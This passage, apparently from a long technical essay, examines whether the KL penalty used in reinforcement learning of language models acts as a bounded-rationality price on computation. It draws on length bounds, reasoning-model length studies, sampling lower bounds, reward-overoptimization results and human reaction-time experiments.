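Length is the one part of a language model's computation that a KL penalty can affect directly. The model makes one forward pass per token, so a 2,000-token response takes a little over twice the computation of a 1,000-token one. Unlike the operations inside a pass, length is visible in the output, so a policy that tends to write longer responses than its reference has a different output distribution and a KL above zero. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If the bounded-rationality reading holds for any part of a trained network's computation, it should hold for length.

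### A bound on the mean length

The bound comes from the same identity as the tilted optimum. Choose any λ above zero and tilt the reference towards longer responses:

q(y) = ref(y) · exp(λ · length(y)) / M(λ),

where M(λ) is the reference's average of exp(λ · length). This q is the tilted optimum when the reward is length itself and the penalty weight is 1/λ. For any policy π,

KL(π, q) = KL(π, ref) − λ · E[length] + log M(λ),

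with the average length taken over the policy's own responses. The left side can't be negative, so

E[length] ≤ ( KL(π, ref) + log E_ref[exp(λ · length)] ) / λ.

Every λ gives a valid bound, and the smallest bound is the most informative. The right side depends on the policy only through its KL, so anyone who knows the KL and the reference's lengths can bound the policy's mean length without inspecting the network.

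Suppose the reference's lengths are roughly normal, with a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 200. The right side is then 1,000 + 20,000λ + KL/λ. For a KL of 2 nats, it is smallest at λ = 0.01, where the last two terms are 200 each and the upper bound on the mean length is 1,400 tokens. The same argument for shorter responses gives a lower bound of 600 tokens. In general, the mean can move by at most 200 · √(2 · KL) tokens in either direction.

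| KL from the reference (nats) | Lowest mean length | Highest mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 960 | 1,040 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,800 |

A policy reaches these limits only if all of its KL comes from changes in response length. If training also changes what the model writes at a given length, that change accounts for part of the KL, so length can shift less for the same total KL.

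The penalty weight β then works much as the theory of bounded rationality predicts. Suppose each token adds 0.001 to the reward. With the normal reference, the tilted optimum writes 40/β more tokens than the reference on average, which is 400 at β = 0.1 and 200 at β = 0.2.

How far a nat of KL can shift the mean length depends on how much the reference's lengths vary. If the reference instead stops with probability 1/1,000 after every token, its mean length is still 1,000 tokens, but 2 nats allow any mean from about 50 to about 4,500. A few reference distributions have such long tails that the average of exp(λ · length) is infinite for every λ > 0, and then the bound gives no upper limit on the mean length. Developers avoid this by capping response length, although the cap may then limit length instead of the penalty.

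### A limit on change

The bound limits how far the mean length can move from the reference's, so a heavy penalty keeps the trained model's outputs long when the reference's are long. For example, if the reference is a reasoning model that writes 18,000 tokens per problem, Ortega and Braun's agent without resources also writes 18,000. Its KL is zero, but it makes 18,000 forward passes for every answer.

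The penalty also discourages shorter reasoning. With the normal reference, a policy that learns to answer in 200 tokens has a KL of at least 8 nats, the same minimum as for a policy that writes 1,800. The penalty may be the same for both, even though the first does a fifth of the reference's computation and the second does nearly twice as much. A penalty on computation would favor the shorter policy.

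The bound also applies only to the number of tokens, whatever the computation per token. The 32-layer network described earlier does about 4 trillion multiplications to write 600 tokens and about 9.6 trillion to write 1,400. A larger network with the same outputs does more multiplications at the same KL.

### KL as a "thinking budget"

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about KL and computation in *ARES*, where an appendix calls their KL term a "principled and operational thinking budget". They train models that answer questions about images and text to reason briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones. Their theorem is the bound above, stated for any measurable cost of a response, such as its length. They also show that maximizing reward under a fixed limit on KL is equivalent to using a KL penalty with a suitable weight. Their training procedure raises the weight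 when the measured KL is above a target and lowers it when the KL is below.

They also use a form of Pinsker's inequality, which bounds both increases and decreases in length. If no response can be longer than M tokens, the mean length can differ from the reference's by at most M · √(2 · KL). This bound is much looser. With a cap of 4,000 tokens and a KL of 2 nats, it allows a change of 8,000 tokens, twice the cap.

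The theorem uses the KL of whole responses, which is the sum of the KLs at each token, but the training loss divides that sum by the number of tokens. We can see the effect of this division by changing only the stopping probability of the reference that stops with probability 1/1,000 after every token.

| Policy's mean length | KL per response (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
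| 1,000 (the reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 0.0007 |

As the stopping probability goes to zero, the KL per response grows without limit, but the KL per token never exceeds about 0.001. A per-token budget larger than that would allow responses of any length in this example. Writing ten times as much has a larger KL per response than writing a tenth as much, but its KL per token is about 20 times smaller. So a per-token penalty could easily do little to limit long reasoning while strongly discouraging short reasoning. Chen and colleagues also reduce the penalty on stretches of text where the model is uncertain, so their loss differs a little more from the quantity in the theorem.

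Their measurements show that lengths moved in both directions during reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 17,895 | 22,619 | +26% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 10,282 | 12,893 | +25% |
| MathVerse-V (mathematics from images) | 3,575 | 3,198 | −11% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 3,012 | 2,258 | −25% |
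| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 1,712 | 1,495 | −13% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 332 | 279 | −16% |

Accuracy rose on all six. This is a good result for anyone who wants a model to use its tokens where they help, but a KL penalty alone would have kept the lengths close to those in the first column.

Another part of the reward is the more likely cause. Chen and colleagues count tokens that mark a step in the reasoning, such as "however" or "therefore", but only where the model was unusually uncertain. When an answer is wrong, the reward is lower if an easy problem had more of these tokens than is typical, or if a hard problem had fewer. They report that response length grows roughly in line with the number of these tokens. The reward therefore pushes length down on easy problems and up on hard ones, which is the pattern in the table. Earlier supervised training on about 224,000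 examples had already taught the model to write more on harder problems.

The ablations, which remove one component at a time, don't isolate the KL term's effect on length either. Without the KL term, responses still became steadily shorter during training. They shortened most in the full method, which has both the KL term and the extra reward. The bound doesn't easily explain this, because a penalty for leaving the reference should slow a change in length, whether the reward pushes it up or down. The researchers see the extra shortening as evidence that the KL term steers the model towards more efficient reasoning. It could equally come from an interaction between the two components, and a single set of training curves can't separate these explanations. The ablation table gives only accuracy, which averaged 53.4 across four benchmarks for the baseline, 54.7 with the KL term alone, 55.2 with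 the extra reward alone and 55.7 with both.

The bound was probably far from binding in any case. If the lengths on AIME25 were roughly normal with a standard deviation of a fifth of the mean, as in the worked example, a 26% increase would need a KL of only 0.87 nats per response, or about 0.00004 nats per token over 22,619 tokens. Only an extremely tight budget would rule out an increase of this size.

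### Measured effects of the penalty weight

The more direct test is to change only the penalty weight, β. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this with PPO in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of why reinforcement learning from human feedback makes responses longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of data: general questions with human ratings (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes (Stack) and conversations with machine-generated preferences (RLCD). Then they tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12.

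If a reward grows in proportion to length and the reference's lengths are normally distributed, the extra length at the tilted optimum is proportional to 1/β, so tripling the penalty weight β should cut the extra length to a third. The last column shows the length this would give.

| Data | Before PPO | β = 0.04 | β = 0.12 | Expected at β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 143 |
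| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 221 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 71 |

The heavier penalty removed most of the extra length on WebGPT but had almost no effect on Stack or RLCD. Stack responses were already close to the 256-token limit, which may hide part of the effect. RLCD responses were well below their limit, so the cap doesn't explain that result. Average reward fell in all three cases, even where length hardly changed, so the penalty did restrain the policy in some way but didn't reliably restrain its length.

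In a second experiment in the same study, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that is highest when a response has a chosen number of tokens, and trained with and without the KL penalty. On WebGPT, where the target was 156 tokens, the mean length was 118 with the penalty and 167 without it. On RLCD, where the target was 120, the means were 98 and 163. On Stack they were nearly equal, at 252 and 248. So in two of the three settings, the penalty kept the model much closer to its starting length, even though the reward depended only on length.

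Part of the reason a penalty restrains length in one setting and not in another may be that a policy can change length easily. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train directly on human preferences instead of using a separate reward model, but start from the same KL-penalized objective. For models of three sizes, they measured how well the length of a response predicts the log ratio between its probabilities under the policy and under the reference. Length predicted this ratio better when the KL budget or the model was smaller. They suggest that a model limited by its size or its KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

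This is about the closest evidence we have that a KL budget and a small network are the same kind of limit. But the result concerns the share of the policy's change that is associated with length. A tight budget can reduce the total change in length even as length accounts for a larger share of the remaining change. The measurements come from a summarization task, and nobody has shown that the two limits act through the same mechanism.

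*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning tends to lengthen models' chains of reasoning, and several groups have found that a KL penalty slows this growth. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, cites an ablation by the Open-Reasoner-Zero project in which the penalty significantly restricted the increase in length. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty limited the range of lengths their translation models explored, and set its weight to zero. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a weight of 0.0001 gave better results and longer responses than a weight of 0.001.

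The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stronger pull towards the reference. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the KL between the policy and the reference fell quickly towards zero in the second stage of training. The bound implies that the length must return to the reference's only if the KL of whole responses is near zero. The report's loss measures KL per token, and 0.0005 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 10,000 tokens. With the normal reference distribution from the worked example, that would allow the length to change by more than 600 tokens.

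*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning* (2026) provides evidence that the penalty also resists shortening. The paper studies rewards computed from a model's own output probabilities rather than from checking its answers. Training on such rewards often makes responses collapse to a very short length. With one of these rewards and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, a KL weight of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse, and responses were still longer at the end of training than without the penalty. With another reward, a run without the penalty filled the maximum length with degenerate text. Adding the penalty prevented that, but the responses became very short.

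In these experiments the KL penalty worked against two opposite failures but didn't hold the reasoning length steady in either case. Developers who want shorter reasoning can add an explicit length penalty to the reward. In *Leash* (2025), this cut the average response on competition mathematics problems from 16,900 tokens to 6,200.

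## Does bounded rationality describe the training process?

Bounded rationality describes training better than it describes a finished network. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, tries out responses, and moves away from the reference as it finds ones that earn more reward, much as Ortega and Braun's agent starts from its prior and deliberates. But the description fits only the search for rewarding responses, and only when nothing guides the learner towards them. Even then, the KL is a poor measure of how much work the search takes.

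### Stopping early

Ortega and colleagues argue that if an agent tried to account for the cost of its own deliberation, it would have to deliberate about that too, at a further cost, and so on without end. They therefore assume that the agent pursues only its utility until its resources run out and interrupt it at a moment it can't predict. It then acts on whatever policy it has reached. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have deliberately traded utility against the cost of deliberation.

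A training run that a developer stops early has the same form, and in one idealized kind of training the match is exact. This training has no penalty for leaving the original reference. Instead, each update moves from the current policy π_t to the policy that maximizes

E[reward] − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t),

where η sets how far a single update can go. By the formula for the tilted optimum, the update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η · reward) and normalizes. After t updates, the factors have multiplied to exp(ηt · reward). The policy is then the tilted optimum of the original reference for the penalty weight

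β = 1/(ηt).

The theory's α, which is 1/β, therefore counts training updates, and stopping after half as many updates is the same as doubling the penalty weight. Real training is messier, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO also contains an implicit penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy.

The number of updates doesn't determine the amount of computation, however. The reference answers the hard question correctly once in 1,000 tries. If η is 0.1, each update raises the odds of a right answer by about 10%, and the policy is right half the time after 69 updates. The learner needs a right answer in the batch to make an update, because if every response earns zero, it has no basis for preferring one over another. A batch just large enough to contain one right answer on average has 1,000 responses at the start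 and two once the policy is right half the time.

| Updates | Equivalent β | Right answers | KL from the reference (nats) | Responses drawn so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 6,600 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.51 | 10,500 |
| 69 | 0.145 | 50% | 2.76 | 10,600 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 95.7% | 6.43 | 10,600 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 99.9998% | 6.91 | 10,700 |

About 62% of the responses come before the KL reaches 0.001 nats. The KL then takes only about 220 more responses to grow from 0.51 to 6.91 nats. Nearly all the searching happens while the policy is still close to the reference, and the KL grows most after the search has largely succeeded.

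### A minimum amount of search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that some training problems require a minimum amount of search. In their model, each time the learner makes a request, it chooses a prompt and a policy and receives one response drawn from that policy, without looking inside the network. They use the number of requests as a proxy for computation, and count reward queries separately because a person's judgement or a formal proof check may be harder to get than another sample. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it ends up with a policy whose score J is within a small margin of the tilted optimum's.

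Each response has d numbers, called its features. A policy multiplies the response's reference probability by exp(s/β) and normalizes, where s is a weighted sum of the features. A language model whose training changes only the last layer works in a similar way, one token at a time. Training consists of finding the right d weights, and the learner can observe a response's features only by sampling it.

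The lower bound assumes that the weights form a vector of length at most 1, that rewards differ by at most 1, and that the family contains the tilted optimum. It also assumes that the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between a response's probabilities under the tilted optimum and the reference, is at most some number C. Consider any algorithm that succeeds on every problem of this kind with at most Y possible responses. It must either make at least Y/8 reward queries or request a number of samples at least proportional to

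min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }.

Making that many reward queries is infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses.

The proof uses a problem with a single good response that the reference rarely produces. A policy in the family produces it with noticeable probability only if its weights point in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can try directions one by one, but their number grows exponentially with d. Otherwise it has to draw from the reference until the good response appears, which takes roughly as many draws as the coverage coefficient. This is the search through a disordered heap that the theory describes, but it happens during training. The bound holds even if the learner can sample from any policy in the family, so moving away from the reference in small steps, as PPO does, doesn't avoid it.

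A heavier penalty guarantees that training needs less search in the worst case because, as shown earlier, it lowers the cap on the coverage coefficient. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the cap is exp(R_max/β), which is about 22,000 for R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, and about 148 if β doubles. But the theorem's lower bound on samples stops growing before the coverage coefficient reaches this cap. At β = 0.1, the term exp(1/(2β)) in the bound is also about 148, so the theorem doesn't establish that a problem with a coverage coefficient of 22,000 needs close to 22,000 samples.

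Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of samples grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference and queries the reward only for pairs whose feature differences aren't well covered by earlier pairs. It then repeatedly estimates the reward, samples responses according to the estimate, and refines the estimate with their rewards. The number of reward queries doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient, so a larger coefficient increases the number of forward passes but not the amount of grading.

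But SpannerSampling's search continues after training ends, because the policy it returns produces each answer by rejection sampling from the reference instead of using a network that answers directly. Each answer takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Foster and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for methods that explore only with policies from the family. These include every method that trains such a policy on some loss function and queries rewards only for its samples, whatever the loss. Assuming a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, no such method can solve every problem with a number of reward queries polynomial in d, 1/β and the required accuracy, and a running time polynomial in those quantities and exp(1/β). So even in this idealized setting, β limits the coverage coefficient but doesn't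 similarly limit the computation of every kind of training. The result doesn't rule out methods that use many more reward queries.

### Searching token by token

The coverage coefficient compares the probabilities of whole responses. Foster and colleagues also define a token-level version, the largest ratio between the probabilities that the tilted optimum and the reference give to any single next token. If the tilted optimum makes each of 128 tokens twice as likely as the reference does, the token-level coefficient is 2 and the whole-response coefficient is 2¹²⁸.

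Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can learn with a number of samples polynomial in the token-level coefficient. Their algorithm works backwards from the last token and relies on being able to restart generation from any partial response. It also assumes that the tilted optimum is itself a token-by-token policy, with each next-token distribution equal to the reference's tilted by a weighted sum of features. A reward that is a weighted sum of features doesn't guarantee this. They call the result a proof of concept because the number of samples depends much more heavily on the other quantities than SpannerSampling's does.

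The assumption matters a great deal. The earlier reversal and hash tasks have the same KL, and both have a token-level coefficient below 2. For the reversal task, a feature that records whether the text so far matches the reversed string is enough to satisfy the assumption, so training can find the answer one bit at a time. For the hash task, the equivalent feature would record whether the text so far matches the hash's input, and nobody knows how to compute that without first finding the input.

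### KL and effort in real training runs

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how KL relates to the amount of optimization in practice. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. They optimized language models against the proxies with PPO or best-of-n and tracked the gold score. It rose at first, then fell as the language models exploited the proxies' mistakes.

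Within any one method, the gold score followed a clean trend in KL. A formula fitted to best-of-n with up to 1,000 draws correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. KL was not comparable across methods, because PPO used far more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. The KL of best-of-n rises with log n, as in the theory, but the KL of PPO without a penalty grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps. Going from 5 nats to 10 therefore takes about 148 times as many draws in best-of-n but only about 1.4 times as many PPO steps.

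PPO's pattern does fit the idealized training run. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the KL after t updates is (ηtσ)²/2, which also grows with the square of t. But in the theory, every nat of deliberation takes the same amount of resources, while in such a run each additional nat takes fewer updates than the one before.

Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods, because a change unrelated to the reward can raise the KL without improving the score, while a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL. KL is an even worse proxy for computation when models differ in size. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, although the larger one does about five times as much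 arithmetic per token.

They also varied the KL penalty. A heavier penalty made the gold score level off sooner, which they compare to early stopping, but it didn't change the score at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The comparison with early stopping has two limits. The first is that, unlike the idealized run, the unpenalized runs can't have been passing through tilted optima. They had a lower proxy reward (the reward the policies were trained on) than penalized runs at the same KL, and a tilted optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy with its KL.

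The other limit is that a penalty, unlike early stopping, doesn't save computation. If a penalized run settles at 10 nats after 500 steps and continues to step 3,000, it does at least six times as much training as an unpenalized run that a developer stops at 10 nats, even though the two policies have the same KL.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that the KL penalty doesn't account for where the reward model is reliable. Its strength is therefore hard to set, and it holds the policy near its starting point even where the policy could safely move further. They separated responses that contained a token unsupported by the reward model's training data in that context from those that didn't. They then used the reward model and the gold model to compare each response with one from the initial model. The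 two models agreed on the better response 76% of the time when every token was supported and 58% of the time otherwise. Responses with unsupported tokens became more common during training. Dai and colleagues penalize only those tokens, and report that this prevents over-optimization better than the alternatives they tested. If they are right, the KL penalty is a rough way to keep a policy where the reward is trustworthy, which has little to do with how much computation it takes to find good responses.

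### A prior instead of a price

The KL term also has a justification that doesn't involve resources. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the term, when only reward counts, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This holds even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. They cite studies of translation, summarization and dialogue in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. Variety is useful even when the user wants a single answer, because a model that keeps a range of answers can express how uncertain it is.

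Adding the KL term gives the Bayesian reading described earlier, in which the reference is the prior and the tilted optimum is the posterior. In this reading, training is variational inference, a search among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. The penalty weight sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence.

The bounded-rationality and Bayesian readings use the same formula but imply different effects of extra computation. If the KL term reflected limited resources, an agent with ten times the resources should be right more often. On the Bayesian reading, more training on the hard question at β = 0.145 brings the policy closer to a posterior that is right half the time, and training stops helping once the policy reaches it. Training with a fixed β fits the Bayesian reading. It would fit bounded rationality only if developers lowered β whenever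 they had more computation available.

Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution, which they call modelling, from producing samples from it, which they call inference. A developer can target the same posterior by training a network to approximate it or by running rejection sampling on the original model. The KL term is part of choosing the target, while the computation is part of inference. I find this the most persuasive objection to calling β a price of computation, because it explains how the same penalty can go with 500 draws per answer in one system and a single draw after a long training run in another.

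The Bayesian account also has gaps, as its proponents acknowledge. It offers little guidance on how to choose β, and it doesn't explain why the average reward in experiments by Bai and colleagues rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL throughout training. The idealized training run does produce this pattern. Every stage of the run is a tilted optimum, so with normally distributed rewards, the average reward rises by σ · √(2 · KL). The interrupted search may therefore describe the path of training better than the Bayesian account does, even if the Bayesian account better explains the penalty.

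### Why developers keep the penalty or drop it

According to Lambert, developers usually add the penalty because they like the style of the model they start from and want to stay close to it. The reference is most often a model trained to follow instructions, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. If the KL measured the total effort of training, switching the reference to a later checkpoint would reset that total to zero.

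The September 2026 version of Lambert's book lists removing the penalty as a common practice in training reasoning models. His reasons are that training runs became longer than in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that the rewards, which often come from checking answers, became harder to exploit. Removing the penalty lets the model explore further. He names RAGEN, Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as examples, and warns that such lists are incomplete because papers don't always mention the techniques they use. Of the papers whose reasons came up earlier, only ARES, with its "thinking budget", connects the penalty to computation.

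In the theory, an agent's resources determine β, and an agent with more resources should have a smaller β. Developers choose the length of a training run and the penalty separately, so longer runs with no penalty match the theory only superficially. The theory would also describe a policy with β = 0 as perfectly rational, but these reasoning models still make mistakes without a KL penalty, so something else limits them.

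Developers have more direct ways to reduce computation. Lambert describes asynchronous updates, which keep processors from sitting idle while a few very long responses finish. INTELLECT-2 applied a small penalty on response length throughout training.

Many teams also train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Lambert explains that a model can't learn from a problem that it always or never solves. The filter also limits the search, because if the reference is right at least 20% of the time and the reward is right-or-wrong, the coverage coefficient is at most 5, whatever β is. The filter would exclude the hard question, which has a success rate of 0.1%.

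### Finding answers and learning them

Training involves finding good responses and changing the weights so that the network produces them more often. The theory of bounded rationality describes only the search for good responses. It describes that search well if good responses are rare under the reference, the reward gives no credit for partial progress, and the learner can find good responses only by sampling. The number of samples needed then depends on the coverage coefficient, which is capped when the penalty weight is above zero. The search can take far fewer samples if the reward or the features reveal partial progress. If the developer has filtered out the hard problems, training involves little search for the theory to describe.

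Changing the weights takes forward passes, and backward passes that calculate how to adjust each weight. The amount of computation depends on the network, the length of the responses and the number of updates, and the theory of bounded rationality has no term for any of these.

Reinforcement learning also has a bound that doesn't come from the penalty. The policy learns from its own responses, so training can reinforce only what the policy already does at least occasionally. Lambert describes experiments in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared reinforcement learning with training on fixed examples. Among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones with a smaller KL from the original model than training on fixed examples did. They traced this to the source of the training responses, and found that pushing probability away from bad responses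 made no discernible difference.

On the hard question, this bound can stop training. A developer with a budget of 500 samples and no KL penalty has a 61% chance of never drawing a right answer. The policy then has nothing to learn from and stays at the reference, with a KL of zero. With 5,000 samples, that chance falls to 0.7%. A policy that fails for this reason is boundedly rational in Simon's ordinary sense, since a larger budget would probably have fixed it.

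## Does bounded rationality describe the learned policy?

A trained policy no longer has a sampling budget, so calling it boundedly rational needs a different justification from the one that partly fits training. Its choices often closely resemble those of an agent penalized for using information, whatever happens inside the network, but this resemblance explains little. The network doesn't compute more on decisions that take it further from the reference, so extra computation can't justify the label. The policy might be the best its hardware can run, which Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality, but a network could be bounded-optimal with or without a KL penalty.

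### Choosing as if information had a price

Ortega and Braun's interrupted agent pursues only utility, but to an outside observer its final policy looks like a deliberate trade-off. Ortega and colleagues therefore distinguish the agent's alleged objective from the one the observer perceives. Similarly, if a trained policy is close to the tilted optimum, anyone who sees only its outputs could describe it as an agent that trades reward against KL divergence at a rate of β per nat.

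Unless the observer knows the reward in advance, the bounded-rationality description fits any policy π that gives every response some probability. If the reward of each response y is set to β · log[π(y)/ref(y)], the tilted optimum is π itself. The description therefore fits policies trained without a KL penalty, and even a network with random weights.

With a fixed reward, the description makes a prediction that can fail. For any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

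log[π(y)/ref(y)] − log[π(y′)/ref(y′)] = [reward(y) − reward(y′)] / β.

Two responses with equal rewards must keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, and a given difference in reward must always multiply the odds by the same factor.

The limited network from the earlier yes-or-no example fails this test. It couldn't distinguish the common prompts, where "yes" was right, from the rare tenth, where "yes" was wrong, so it answered "yes" 83% of the time on all of them. Solving the equation for β on the common prompts alone gives about 0.63 instead of the true 0.5. On the rare prompts, where the network is right only 17% of the time, it gives about −0.63. In the theory, a negative β describes an agent that minimizes utility, so an observer would conclude that the network was minimizing utility on the rare prompts, when it just couldn't recognize them.

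Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about what an as-if account explains. In many models of human thought, people compute the best response to their situation, although the computation is NP-hard. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend these models by arguing that people only need to behave as if they did the calculation, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) examines this defence. Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer object that as-if models are "silent about the actual process".

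van Rooij and colleagues make a different objection. They go through five things that "as if" could mean and conclude that none of them removes the difficulty, because whatever process produces the behaviour still has to be one that can run in the time available.

The meaning closest to a trained network is offline computation, in which evolution or learning did the hard computation beforehand. Learning might have settled which function the agent should compute, but that doesn't make the function any easier to compute for a new input. Or learning might have stored the answer to every possible input. That would help, but people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences, and no stored list covers them all. A language model also has to answer prompts that weren't in its training data.

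If the agent instead uses a shortcut that sometimes gives a different answer, van Rooij and colleagues say that the correct description of the agent is the shortcut's own input-output function. The intractable function may still be a useful working hypothesis until someone finds the function the agent actually computes. So where the tilted optimum is infeasible to compute, as in the SAT examples, describing a trained network as that optimum is wrong for at least some prompts. The argument is weaker for everyday tasks, where the network may come close to the optimum on nearly every prompt.

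An as-if account can be useful when nobody needs to know the process. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* deliberately leaves out the causes of limited rationality, so that researchers can simulate imperfect traders or drivers with ordinary reinforcement learning. Even there, the KL can be the wrong penalty. In an experiment the paper examines, groups of four people decided, over 20 rounds, how many of 40 tokens to put into a shared pool. Most changes from one round to the next were smaller than five tokens. The KL ignores the distance between choices, so the penalty for moving from 10 tokens to 11 is the same as for moving from 10 to 40 if both new amounts were equally likely beforehand.

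Icard's *Resource Rationality* uses the theory of rational choice under limited resources both as a standard for judging decisions and as a source of hypotheses about how mental processes work. If we claim only that a trained policy behaves as if it were boundedly rational, we lose the second use. To recover it, we would need the theory to predict something about the computation behind each answer.

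### Reaction times

The natural prediction is that decisions further from the default take longer. Psychologists have tested this on people, using reaction time to measure work.

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, recruited 200 people online. On each trial, participants saw one of three pictures and had up to two seconds to press one of three keys. They learned by trial and error which key earned a reward. Lai and Gershman measured policy complexity, the mutual information between pictures and keys, which is how much a person's key press reveals about the picture. If the pictures are equally common and each has its own key, a perfect policy has a complexity of 1.58 bits. If two of the pictures share a key, it has a complexity of 0.92 bits. Always pressing the same key gives a complexity of zero. Policy complexity equals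 the average KL between a person's choices for each picture and their overall choices, so their overall choices act as the reference.

In the theory behind the experiment, the brain chooses a key by reading a compressed code for the action one bit at a time. If it reads at a constant rate, reaction time should rise linearly with complexity. Lai and Gershman had already found that lower complexity predicted shorter reaction times in a related learning task. That correlation could also arise because careful participants are slower and more accurate, so changing the available time is a more informative test.

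In that test, Lai and Gershman kept the rewards the same and cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Complexity fell by half a standard deviation of the differences between the two conditions, and average reward fell by about as much. Two of the three pictures shared a key, and with the shorter limit people pressed that key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong. This kind of mistake was expected, because a tilted optimum with a heavier penalty stays closer to the default.

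Other results from the same study show that complexity isn't the only thing that sets reaction time. When a single picture made up 60% of the trials instead of a third, people responded faster without a significant change in complexity, though they also had more trials in total (150 instead of 90). In some conditions, complexity rose during learning while reaction times kept falling. Lai and Gershman account for this by adding the entropy of the person's choices to their model, so that someone who is still undecided takes longer. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* suggests another factor, predicting that people who choose among more distinct actions will be slower.

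Once people have learned which key goes with each picture, they can respond quickly with a policy that depends heavily on the picture, which looks much like amortization. If it is amortization, reaction time tracks policy complexity best in people who are still working out their answers, and a trained network is at the opposite extreme because it finishes all its practice before it answers anything.

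*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) contains no measurements of reaction time, although it seems to extend the reaction-time result to reinforcement learning. Wu and Sims simulated agents on two small grids, one with holes to avoid and one with a cliff, and penalized them for departing from their own long-run action frequencies. Using penalty weights from 0 to 5 and 50 random seeds, they report that heavier penalties gave faster reaction times and that agents were slowest next to holes and above the cliff.

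The simulated reaction times come from a formula, a baseline of 0.001 plus the KL in the current square, with constants that Wu and Sims call arbitrary. By definition, they fall when the KL falls. The simulated agent picks each move by looking up four stored numbers and converting them into probabilities, which takes the same arithmetic in every square and at every penalty weight. The formula could still be a good hypothesis about animals or people, and an experiment could check its predictions for each location.

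As with the simulated agent, a language model's time per token, the analogue of reaction time, does not change with KL, because the model's architecture and the length of the text fix the work for each token.

### A network with a search attached

Artificial agents do show the predicted pattern when they search before each decision. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (Hihn, Gottwald and Braun, 2018), a small neural network proposes a first action. The agent then considers a slightly different action and switches to it if its utility is higher, and sometimes even if it is lower. It repeats this for a set number of steps, then takes the action it has reached. The network trains on these final actions, so that later searches start from better actions.

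The task had six situations, each with a single best action on a scale from 0 to 1. Both the information in the agent's choices and their average utility rose with the number of steps. The researchers used the number of steps as a stand-in for the KL, which would have been hard to compute. In language model training, the KL is easy to estimate, and some readers instead take it as a stand-in for the number of steps. That can work only if the system takes a variable number of steps.

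This agent's network takes one pass to propose the first action, however good the network has become, and all the variation in effort comes from the search that follows. If we removed the search and used the network's proposal directly, we would have an ordinary trained policy, and its effort would not vary with the KL.

Hihn and colleagues nevertheless apply the theory to both parts. They point out that their network, a variational autoencoder, has its own KL term in its training objective, so they say its optimization can also be viewed as a bounded-rational choice. This is correct about the formula, but the autoencoder's KL term doesn't determine a number of steps, whereas their search stops after a number of steps they chose.

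### The best program for a given machine

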